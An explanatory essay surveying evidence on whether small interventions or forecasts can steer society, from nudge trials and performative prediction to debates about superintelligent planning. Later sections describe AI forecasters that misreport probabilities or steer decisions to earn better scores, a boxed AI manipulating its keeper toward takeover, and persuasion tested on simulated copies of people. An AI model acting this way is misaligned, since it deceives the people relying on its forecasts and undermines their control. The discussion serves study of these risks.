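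Selective publication can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a nudge really adds 1 point, and many small trials test it with a standard error of 2 points. An estimate must be above about 3.9 points to be significant, and only 7% of the trials will produce one that high. Those estimates will average 4.8 points, so a journal that prints only significant results will report almost five times the true effect. If the trials are large enough to have a standard error of 0.3 points, more than 90% will be significant, and their estimates will average 1.05 points.

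An AI that learned about nudges from journals would pick up the same exaggeration unless something corrected it. In the 2020 version of the paper, most forecasters overestimated what the nudge units had achieved, but people who worked on nudges for a living, and so had access to the full record, were almost perfectly calibrated.

An effect of even 1.4 percentage points could decide a close election if a planner nudged millions of voters. But most nudges aim at one immediate action, such as filling in a form, and the trials don't show that these nudges change the course of people's lives.

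### Effects that lasted

The best-known evidence for a cheap intervention with lasting effects comes from a deworming programme. In 1998, a charity began giving deworming drugs to pupils at 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where more than 90% of children were infected. The schools started in three groups, so some pupils got two or three more years of treatment than others. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in *Worms* (2004) that treatment cut absence from school by a quarter.

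Researchers then tracked the pupils. Joan Hamory, Miguel and colleagues found in *Twenty-Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (2021) that those who got the extra years of treatment spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour than the others. A year of pills costs well under a dollar per child, so the return would be very large.

Researchers have long disputed this finding. In 2015 Alexander Aiken and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found errors. Correcting them removed much of the apparent benefit to children at schools a few kilometres away. Miguel and Kremer replied that their main results survived. Reviews for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, have found that treating all the children in an area does little on average for their weight, blood or school performance. If that is right, it is hard to see how the pills could raise their incomes twenty years later.

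Defenders answer that many of those trials treated children who mostly had no worms, whereas infection in western Kenya was unusually widespread. However, the income estimates are imprecise, and most of the gain went to men and to pupils who were older at the time. The charity evaluator GiveWell long took a middle position, counting only about 13% of the measured effect on income. That would reduce a 14% gain to about 2%, which is still large relative to the cost of a few pills.

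Deworming also doesn't contradict Stevenson's claim, because she excludes treatments that act on the body. Her claim is about attempts to change people's behaviour or circumstances, and long-term studies of those attempts have found mixed results.

In West Bengal, very poor families received livestock, training and a small allowance. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Garima Sharma followed them for ten years in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (2021). The gains grew for seven years and remained after ten, partly because the families had become able to send someone away for better-paid work. This looks like a real cascade, though the initial help was not a small change for families that poor.

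Uganda gave young people about $400 each to start a trade. After four years, they were earning 38% more than those who hadn't received a grant. In *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (2020), Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that the two groups' earnings had converged nine years after the grants. The recipients had kept their gains, but the others had caught up by finding other ways to raise their incomes. Stevenson's orange suggests that people return to where they started, but an intervention's effect can also fade because the same change would have happened later without it.

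The most direct challenge to Stevenson comes from Liberia, where Blattman and colleagues ran a trial with 999 men involved in crime. Eight weeks of group therapy and a $200 grant reduced crime and violence, and the reduction was still there ten years later, mostly among the men at highest risk. Stevenson considers such lasting effects rare. Given what happened to Project HOPE, though, it would be unwise to count on the same result elsewhere until someone replicates it.

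### From one place to another

Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020) examined how well one study's results predict another's, using 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. For a typical programme and outcome, the result of one study correctly predicted whether another would find a positive or negative effect 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

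Predicting the size of an effect was harder still. A forecast based on the average of similar studies typically missed by about two and a half times that average. For example, if a programme raised school enrolment by 4 points on average, a forecast for a new place would typically be wrong by about 10 points.

Cook and Ludwig mention a Mexican scheme that paid mothers if their children attended school and had health checks. It worked well in Mexico and less consistently in New York, perhaps simply because most New York children were already doing both. An AI could have checked the attendance figures in advance and expected a smaller effect.

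An intervention can also fail for reasons that are hard to find in any dataset, such as who runs it. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned schools to receive an extra teacher on a short contract, managed by either a charity or the government. Pupils' test scores rose when the charity ran the scheme but did not change when the government did. A planner who had studied only the charity's version would not have known that the same scheme would fail under the government.

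As one remedy, Vital City's *Causal Research* suggests running trials faster and in more settings, so that researchers learn which effects depend on the setting. This would also give an AI much better data to learn from.

### Can AI predict the results of experiments?

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects. A typical experiment showed people a message and measured whether it changed their opinion. The researchers asked GPT-4 how various kinds of Americans would answer and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so GPT-4 was not just recalling results.

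A high correlation means that the model was good at telling larger effects from smaller ones. It can still get their sizes wrong, and GPT-4 overestimated them. Such experiments also measure answers that people give within minutes, while a planner needs to know what people will do years later.

Newer models do well on a harder test. In Vivalt's 2026 comparison, which used mostly field trials in economics, GPT-6 Astra clearly beat a forecast of "no effect" every time, based on Rossi's iron law. So language models can now predict with some accuracy which ordinary programmes work and how well.

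### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

A planner might prefer to try its ideas on a simulated population first. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes 1960s simulations of American presidential elections and international crises, which researchers built partly to help decision-makers test scenarios.

Language models have made the simulated people far more lifelike. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer a standard survey as that person. The model's answers matched the person's answers 85% as well as the person's own answers matched when they retook the survey two weeks later.

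A larger test in 2025 found weaker results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on real people and on simulated "twins" built from their answers to long questionnaires. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's responses and their twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' responses varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of the group's average answer. Many of the questions Park's team used were about stable attitudes, which an interview is likely to reveal. Peng's team asked for reactions to unfamiliar situations, which is closer to what a planner would want to know.

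Training helps somewhat. Akaash Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. On studies it had not seen, the spread of its answers was 26% closer to that of human answers than before the training.

False positives are a more serious problem for someone looking for a small change with a large effect. Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou used three language models from 2024 in place of the participants in 156 published psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced about three-quarters of the main effects. But when the original study had found no significant effect, the models still produced one 68% to 83% of the time.

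These simulated people also answered one at a time, whereas real people influence each other, as the listeners in the music experiment did.

### Searching for a rare lever

Suppose a planner has 1,000 ideas for interventions, and ten of them work. If researchers test them all in trials that detect 80% of the ones that work and wrongly pass 2.5% of those that don't, about 33 will pass, but only eight of those will work. This alone could explain why so many promising programmes fail when tried again. A second trial of the 33 would leave about seven, of which six would work.

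An AI could make the search much cheaper by screening the ideas first. The results depend heavily on how often it raises false alarms:

| Screening before any trial | Ideas left to test | Ideas among them that work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 |
| Passes 90% of ideas that work and 10% of those that don't | 108 | 9 |
| Passes 80% of ideas that work and 70% of those that don't | 701 | 8 |

A model like the one in the second row would avoid almost 90% of the trials and miss only one good idea. The model in the third row has a false alarm rate similar to that of the simulated participants in Cui's study, and would be of little use. Nobody has yet shown which row describes the best models of late 2026 when they judge ideas that people haven't already selected as promising. Vivalt's trials don't settle this, because researchers had designed and funded every programme in them.

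A planner that searches a million ideas for the largest predicted effect will also tend to pick ideas that look good only because of mistakes in its model, as happened in the search for ways to stop rain. Real trials can catch these mistakes, but only for interventions that researchers can repeat on many people.

AI may also make possible interventions that earlier reformers could not have tried. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory, responding to the reasons each person gave. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. But many psychologists had thought such beliefs were almost immune to evidence, so the result supports the idea that researchers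 can find effects with new tools that they missed with old ones.

None of these trials tests the strongest version of the claim, in which a planner finds a single act, suited to one person at one moment, that redirects a country. Trials give roughly the same treatment to hundreds of people and measure the average effect, so they could miss an act that would be decisive in one case and useless in all the others. Stevenson's evidence can't rule out such acts, and the failed assassinations suggest that some exist. But they are almost impossible to verify, because a planner can try a plan to redirect a country only once and has no control group, whereas researchers can use thousands of trials to check how far to trust a model's forecasts about job training.

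## What happens when people react to the forecast?

People in a randomised trial rarely hear what anyone expects them to do. But if a forecast reaches the people it concerns, they can act on it, and the forecast then becomes one of the causes of what happens.

### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The prophet can then cite the result as proof of having been right all along. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, an example Laplace also used, because predictions can't affect its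 orbit.

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions because they believed that black workers broke strikes. This also shut black workers out of many jobs, so thousands had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. The strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted black workers. An AI trained on the earlier records would have predicted strikebreaking accurately, and unions that relied on its forecasts to exclude black workers would have continued to cause it.

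In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that fails because people change their behaviour in response to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low. Such a forecast scores badly for accuracy but may do a lot of good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it.

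### Popper's argument about knowledge

According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the philosopher Karl Popper called Merton's idea the "Oedipus effect". But Popper also thought history was unpredictable for a more basic reason. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history from laws. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, explains that Popper started from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Popper argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who fully predicted tomorrow's discovery would already have made it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

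McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation and could not have known how much farming would improve. Marx's case is odder because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read about capitalism's weaknesses and correct them before any revolution came.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has defined future knowledge as whatever nobody knows yet. That definition implies that we have none of it now, but not that there will be much of it or that it will affect any given outcome. People can also foresee a discovery in outline, as when some predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some critics but finds that his argument rests on a weak form of the historicism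 it attacks.

Popper's argument seems sound against anyone, including an AI, who claims to foresee the whole of history. A very capable AI might make discoveries long before people would, but it could not list its own later discoveries without having already made them. The argument is much weaker against a short-term forecast of one outcome. New knowledge will rarely decide an election six months away, but over a century it could change almost anything a planner cared about. Popper accepted that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under specified conditions.

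### A forecast that survives publication

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a published forecast could make it wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him by showing that a forecast can take those reactions into account, as Perdomo (2025) describes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

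Simon's example was an election. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that if a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, the actual share is

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Suppose a candidate gets 55% of the vote if a pollster publishes a forecast of 50%, and 65% if the pollster publishes 70%. More generally, publishing a forecast of p leads to a result of 0.3 + 0.5p. The two are equal only when p = 0.6, so a pollster who publishes 60% is right even though the forecast changes the result.

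The same reasoning works for any reaction without sudden jumps. If the pollster publishes 0%, the actual share can't be lower than the forecast, and if the pollster publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So as p rises from 0 to 1, R(p) − p goes from zero or above to zero or below. Because R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast there is self-consistent. For several quantities at once, the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

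This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

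A correct forecast can also be impossible if people's reaction changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. In a simplified example from Boeken and his co-authors, a government imposes distancing only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. For example, a forecast of 80% leads to distancing and no outbreak, and a forecast of 20% leads to no distancing and a certain outbreak.

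One remedy is to forecast what will happen under each decision. For example, a forecast of few infections with distancing and many without it is correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists do this when they give future temperatures for several levels of emissions. This approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. A planner needs this kind of forecast anyway to know the effect of an action.

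Perdomo handles jumps another way, by having the forecaster choose at random between slightly different forecasts. He proves that a forecaster who does this can learn to be accurate on average, however people react. But the forecaster has to learn from many similar cases, and the guaranteed limit on error shrinks only with the square root of their number. The method could therefore help a school system predict which of its thousands of pupils will struggle, but it would not help a planner who has to forecast a single war.

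### Choosing which accurate forecast to publish

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if it were published. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with equal savings and enough cash to repay 30 of them at once. The depositors all trust the same forecaster. If she predicts a run, they all withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if she predicts no run, nobody withdraws and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, and she decides the bank's future by choosing which one to publish.

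This is the clearest case of a small change that settles an outcome. One sentence is enough to destroy a sound bank. The forecaster does not need to know who will be first in the queue, and the bank is unlikely to reopen after it fails. She does need several things to be true, though:

- Enough depositors must see the forecast. If only 25 do, the bank can repay them all and stay open.
- They must believe it. If all 100 see it but 75 ignore it, the bank also survives.
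- No rival forecast can be more convincing. If the central bank says that the bank is safe and 80 depositors trust the central bank instead, only 20 withdraw.
- Both outcomes must be possible in the first place. If the government guarantees all deposits, people have little reason to withdraw, and a prediction of a run will simply be wrong.

The sentence is a small change only because people already trust the forecaster, and that trust may have taken years to earn. She can use this power without losing their trust because her predictions keep coming true.

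The bank's depositors are what Palacio-Vera calls "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road that they expect to be busy. A forecaster can't choose between a jam and an empty road in the same way, because predicting a jam sends drivers elsewhere. Palacio-Vera finds that when nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is getting people to believe the forecaster, but when there are many hermits, it is working out what would have happened anyway.

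### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, brought this problem into machine learning, where developers usually assume that a model's predictions don't affect the data. In practice, people react to the predictions, which changes the data, and developers retrain the model on the new data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which each new model can change the data again.

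The 2020 paper distinguishes two goals. A forecast is performatively stable if, once people have reacted to it, no other forecast would fit the resulting data better. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when we judge each possible forecast by the world it would create. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that a stable forecast does well in hindsight, while optimality depends on what would have happened under other forecasts.

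A well-calibrated forecast can score much worse than another forecast would have. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches randomly between 50% and just above it is well calibrated and, given the data, has nothing to gain from changing. Yet the average Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who says 0% makes the chance 1% and scores 0.01, and one who says 100% makes it 99% and gets the same score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already shown that methods for finding stable forecasts can lead to the largest possible error.

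A planner in that imaginary world could make the event 99% likely just by predicting it. A forecast affects few real events so strongly.

"Optimal" also depends on what developers choose to measure, which can be accuracy or the result they want, such as fewer deaths. Boeken and his co-authors warn that a correct forecast may be harmful. Suppose a hospital withholds a treatment from patients with a poor predicted chance of survival. If the treatment would have saved them, the predictions are accurate partly because the hospital acted on them.

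### What rewards for accuracy encourage

Forecasters normally get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. This stops being true when the forecast affects the event, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

We can see why by applying the election formula to a fundraising appeal. If the forecaster says the chance of success is p, the actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5p, and the expected Brier score is 0.3 − 0.1p. The honest, self-consistent forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24. If the forecaster says that success is certain, the chance rises to 80% and the expected score improves to 0.20. That forecast is wrong by 20 points but gets a better score because it makes the event easier to predict.

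Oesterheld and his co-authors also describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Readers' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a reward for accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. The AI gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score of 0.054 by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely.

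The researchers prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is completely certain. In 948 randomly generated toy worlds, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can keep the forecaster as close to honest as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But the penalty for the same mistake must then be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. No rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that standard scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. It proposed a simple class of rules to avoid this, in a model that includes audits.

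A forecaster asked only for the effects of each decision can still have an incentive to manipulate the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which someone wants to choose the plan more likely to succeed. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. If the forecaster reports this truthfully, the decision-maker picks A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster lies and gives A only 20%, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected score improves to about 0.19 because B's failure is easier to predict.

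Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the other. The decision-maker accepts the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster says 20% for A and the other truthfully says 50%, the decision-maker still picks A, and the liar loses by an expected 0.09. Neither gains by steering the decision-maker towards an easier question, because that question would be just as easy for the other forecaster. In a toy environment, training AI forecasters this way made them more accurate and could remove manipulative habits they had already learned.

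Developers could also train an AI to make its forecasts match what happens, without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and his co-authors show that under suitable conditions this leads to self-consistent forecasts. If more than one forecast is self-consistent, chance may decide which one the AI reaches. In the newspaper example, an AI that starts at 59% and keeps correcting its forecast to match readers' reactions will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 61% will drift up to 90%.

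So far, the evidence for this kind of steering comes from proofs and toy simulations. Hudson lists several ways it could arise in practice even if no developer intended it. For example, a model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or companies might keep only the models that score best. Such an AI could push events towards predictable outcomes that nobody chose.

### The Lucas critique

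People can also react to a policy without hearing the forecast behind it. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies, a critique that Perdomo calls a turning point in macroeconomics. The models predicted the effects of a new policy using relations found in past data. But some of those relations depend on what people expect, and people change their expectations when the policy changes, so the relations may no longer hold.

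Here is a simple example. Suppose that

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical country, inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%. Occasionally it rises unexpectedly to 4%, businesses mistake the higher prices for stronger demand, and unemployment falls from 6% to 5%. A planner who studies these years decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Unemployment falls to 5% in the first year. Then people come to expect 4% inflation, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%.

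Unlike someone who bans summits because more wars follow them, the planner has identified a real cause. The extra inflation did reduce unemployment, and a randomised trial of surprise inflation would have confirmed it. But the effect depended on people not expecting the inflation, and they come to expect it once the policy is permanent.

The critique is most damaging to plans that repeat the same change. A single unexpected change can still work, as it did in the first year, but its effect may not last. Plans that don't depend on what people expect, such as treating a disease that people have no way to avoid, are much less vulnerable to it.

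### What secrecy changes

People can't react to a forecast they don't know about, so private forecasts are easier to get right. But a private forecast has no effect unless the planner acts on it, and people may notice what the planner does. An investor who secretly expects a company's shares to rise and buys a large number will push up the price, and other traders can infer from this that someone knows something.

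A secret forecast may also become wrong if it leaks. Suppose the election candidate would get 50% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A secret forecast of 50% would then be right, but if a newspaper printed it, the candidate would get 55%.

A planner who keeps forecasts secret also loses the power that the bank's forecaster had, which depended on telling people. But Palacio-Vera notes that a forecaster who knew precisely how far people would believe a public forecast could publish a false one while privately holding a correct one. The fundraising forecaster does this when announcing that an appeal is certain to succeed while privately giving it an 80% chance. Over fifty such appeals, about ten would fail, and donors would see that the forecasts were too high. If there were only one appeal, even a failure would show only that the forecaster had been wrong once.

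### When many people ask similar AIs

Suppose 1,000 drivers can each take either of two equally good roads. If 20 of them ask an AI which road will be quicker and follow its advice, they barely affect the traffic. If all 1,000 ask the same AI and follow the same answer, they will end up in a jam on the recommended road. The AI could prevent this by sending half of them each way, provided it can count how many are asking. Several companies' AIs trained on similar data might all recommend the same road, with none of them able to count all the drivers asking.

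The danger with trackers is that giving many people similar advice will bring about what it predicts. If the bank's depositors each privately ask a chatbot whether their money is safe, and the chatbots all give the same warning, the effect is much the same as a public announcement. Widespread use of similar AIs would therefore make it easier to meet the conditions under which a forecast decides the outcome, because many people would in effect be listening to one forecaster with few rivals. Anyone who could slightly alter that forecaster's answers could have a very large effect.

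Competition between forecasters helps only if they differ. Hudson's scheme relies on a rival that predicts correctly when the other forecaster is wrong, and two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Oesterheld and his co-authors find that prediction markets settle close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has only a small influence on the price. But if thousands of traders take their probabilities from one model, that model can move the price as much as a single very large trader.

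## Can a capable planner reach its goal without foreseeing the path?

A chess player also reacts to everything an opponent does, but a human almost always loses to a strong chess program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. We could not predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, because anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish. But we could easily predict that it would beat us. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as AIs that steer events in the real world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

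Even the chess engine Stockfish can't predict how a game will go. The rules determine the position after each move, but there are far too many possible games for any machine to examine them all. Stockfish searches some of them, picks a move, and searches again after its opponent replies.

A simple model shows how a winner can be predictable even when the path isn't. Suppose two sides compete in 601 separate exchanges, and the side that wins most of them reaches its goal. The stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each one. Nobody can predict a single exchange much more accurately than by tossing a coin, but the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning overall. With only 25 exchanges, its chance would be 69%.

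A player like Stockfish wins through many moves, each responding to what has just happened, which is very different from fixing the future with a few early changes. If the two sides were equally strong and a planner secured only the first of the 601 exchanges, its overall chance of winning would rise from 50% to less than 52%. A planner that works like Stockfish has to keep acting until the end, so people have time to notice and perhaps stop it.

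The argument also assumes that greater skill reliably wins. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn as children to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, so no AI can beat them. In chess, people play far below the best possible standard, which leaves room for an AI to beat them. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times, so an AI could beat a person only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table. How far greater skill would help an AI in politics depends largely on which of these games politics resembles.

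### The case that intelligence helps less with long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence gives diminishing returns as plans get longer. A sophisticated forecaster can do much better than simple rules of thumb when predicting a few days or months ahead. Further ahead, chance and the reactions of many people dominate, so the simple rules do about as well as anything else. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any.

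Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could check whether market share rose. The AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which it could justify only with an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in a world with so much chance. They add that people facing a hostile long-term planner would have powerful AI tools of their own.

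Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of large companies 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

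AI Impacts replies that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. If more charismatic people tend to score somewhat lower on tests, the Swedish figures would look the same even if intelligence were very useful to leaders. The figures also cover only the human range of ability, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside that range.

Barak and Edelman's point about training seems stronger. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards, which may arrive only at the end. If each step of a hundred-step plan has a 10% chance of hitting a dead end, the plan succeeds only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the system hardly ever has a success to learn from.

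Rewarding progress along the way can help, but it may teach a planner to make the wrong choices. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) compares pairs of positions in eight strategy games and finds that the current score is misleading about their long-term value in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. An investment that will help later can look like a loss today. Chess programs can learn from millions of complete games and can return to an earlier position to try a different move, which nobody can do with a country.

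### Which arguments chaos affects

AI Impacts describes a story people tell about a superintelligent AI locked in a box. The AI says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of argument ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the plan would depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence could predict.

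The story is an extreme version of the claim that an AI could foresee the future and fix it with small changes now. Its critics have heard it only in conversation, though, and say that few people base their worries on it.

Chaos matters more for arguments in which an AI tries thousands of messages on a simulated copy of someone and then sends the real person the one that worked. If chaos makes the person's responses unpredictable, the AI would have to rely on general rules about how people respond. Those rules could still be very good. AI Impacts suspects that persuasion has a fairly low upper limit, but has not checked this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed.

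Other arguments still hold because a planner can sometimes remove the chaos. For example, engineers run solid parts along tracks so that the parts can't move unpredictably. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner would have a reason to make its surroundings less chaotic, and notes that planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. An AI might therefore find it easier to simplify a society than to forecast it, though reorganising a society to make it predictable would be a very large change.

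### How much room is left above human planners?

People plan successfully even though the world is full of systems that nobody can predict. They find regularities, and they avoid or tame the systems that lack them. For instance, a double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Some sceptics argue that a superintelligence could not plan well enough to take over, because planning needs prediction. A common reply is that the same argument would show that people can't plan either. To show that chaos would stop an AI, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities.

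This refutes the claim that chaos makes superhuman planning impossible, but it is a weaker objection to Barak and Edelman's argument. They accept that an AI could make long-term plans and doubt only that it would plan much better than people with AI tools, which is consistent with the success of human planning. AI Impacts still thinks they go too far, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On this view, chaos makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller than we might expect, but not close to zero.

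In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala approaches the question through research on human experts. People become experts when the same signs reliably precede the same results and they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters work in such conditions, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers mostly don't. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-term political forecasters have almost no reliable signs to learn from. They argued that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

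Kahneman and Klein put warfare and poker in another category. Both are very uncertain, but some moves reliably improve the odds. Such moves are enough for a planner who can keep adapting, but not for one who must choose a single move and then stop intervening.

Sotala expects AI to predict much better than people, even if prediction has real limits. People's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead, apparently without considering vastly more factors. A shock that nobody foresaw may also have fairly predictable consequences. Superforecasters might not have anticipated the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could have estimated afterwards whether the United States would threaten the Taliban. A planner that works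 out the consequences faster than others could benefit from events it never predicted.

These are good reasons to expect an advantage, but the superforecasters' results cover less than a year. A larger simulation also helps only if the planner knows how its parts behave. Sotala describes a professor who used three variables to forecast Poland's move to a market economy. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly because the government closed factories less ruthlessly than it had promised. He could add the government's caution to his next model only after the first had failed. An AI would also have to learn about some variables from failed forecasts.

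### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules and one opponent, and both players see the whole board. In politics, people hide their intentions, luck matters, many groups compete at once, and the winners can rewrite the rules. AI has recently become very good at several other games that have some of these features.

Stratego is a wargame in which each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos uses the opponent's moves to guess the hidden ranks, then plays out its options against several plausible guesses. Against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, it won 15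 games, lost one and drew four.

In Generals.io, two players fight on a grid, and each sees only the squares they own and those next to them. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Each turn lasts half a second, so some of its advantage may come from speed instead of planning.

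These results make it hard to argue that hidden information protects people from a better planner, but they also show that hidden information makes the better planner's win less certain. The Generals.io program is the best player in the world, yet it lost 26% of its games against one human and 36% against the other. With a 74% chance of winning each game, it would be about 99% likely to win most of a 21-game match, but someone who loses a war or an election may not get another try.

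Straka and colleagues also had to deal with rare rewards, because the program learned only from wins and losses, and a beginner almost never captures the enemy's base by accident. They started with the bases two to six squares apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. This worked because they had a simulator that followed the game's rules exactly. Sokota and colleagues likewise think their methods suit problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator, and nobody has such a simulator for a society.

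All the Generals.io results are for two players. Games with more players are difficult in a different way, because the weaker players can combine against the strongest. Such alliances are central to the board game Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that players negotiate in private and nothing binds them to their promises, so trust can decide the game. Meta's program Cicero reached a human level at Diplomacy in 2022, but that falls far short of being able to beat every alliance people might form.

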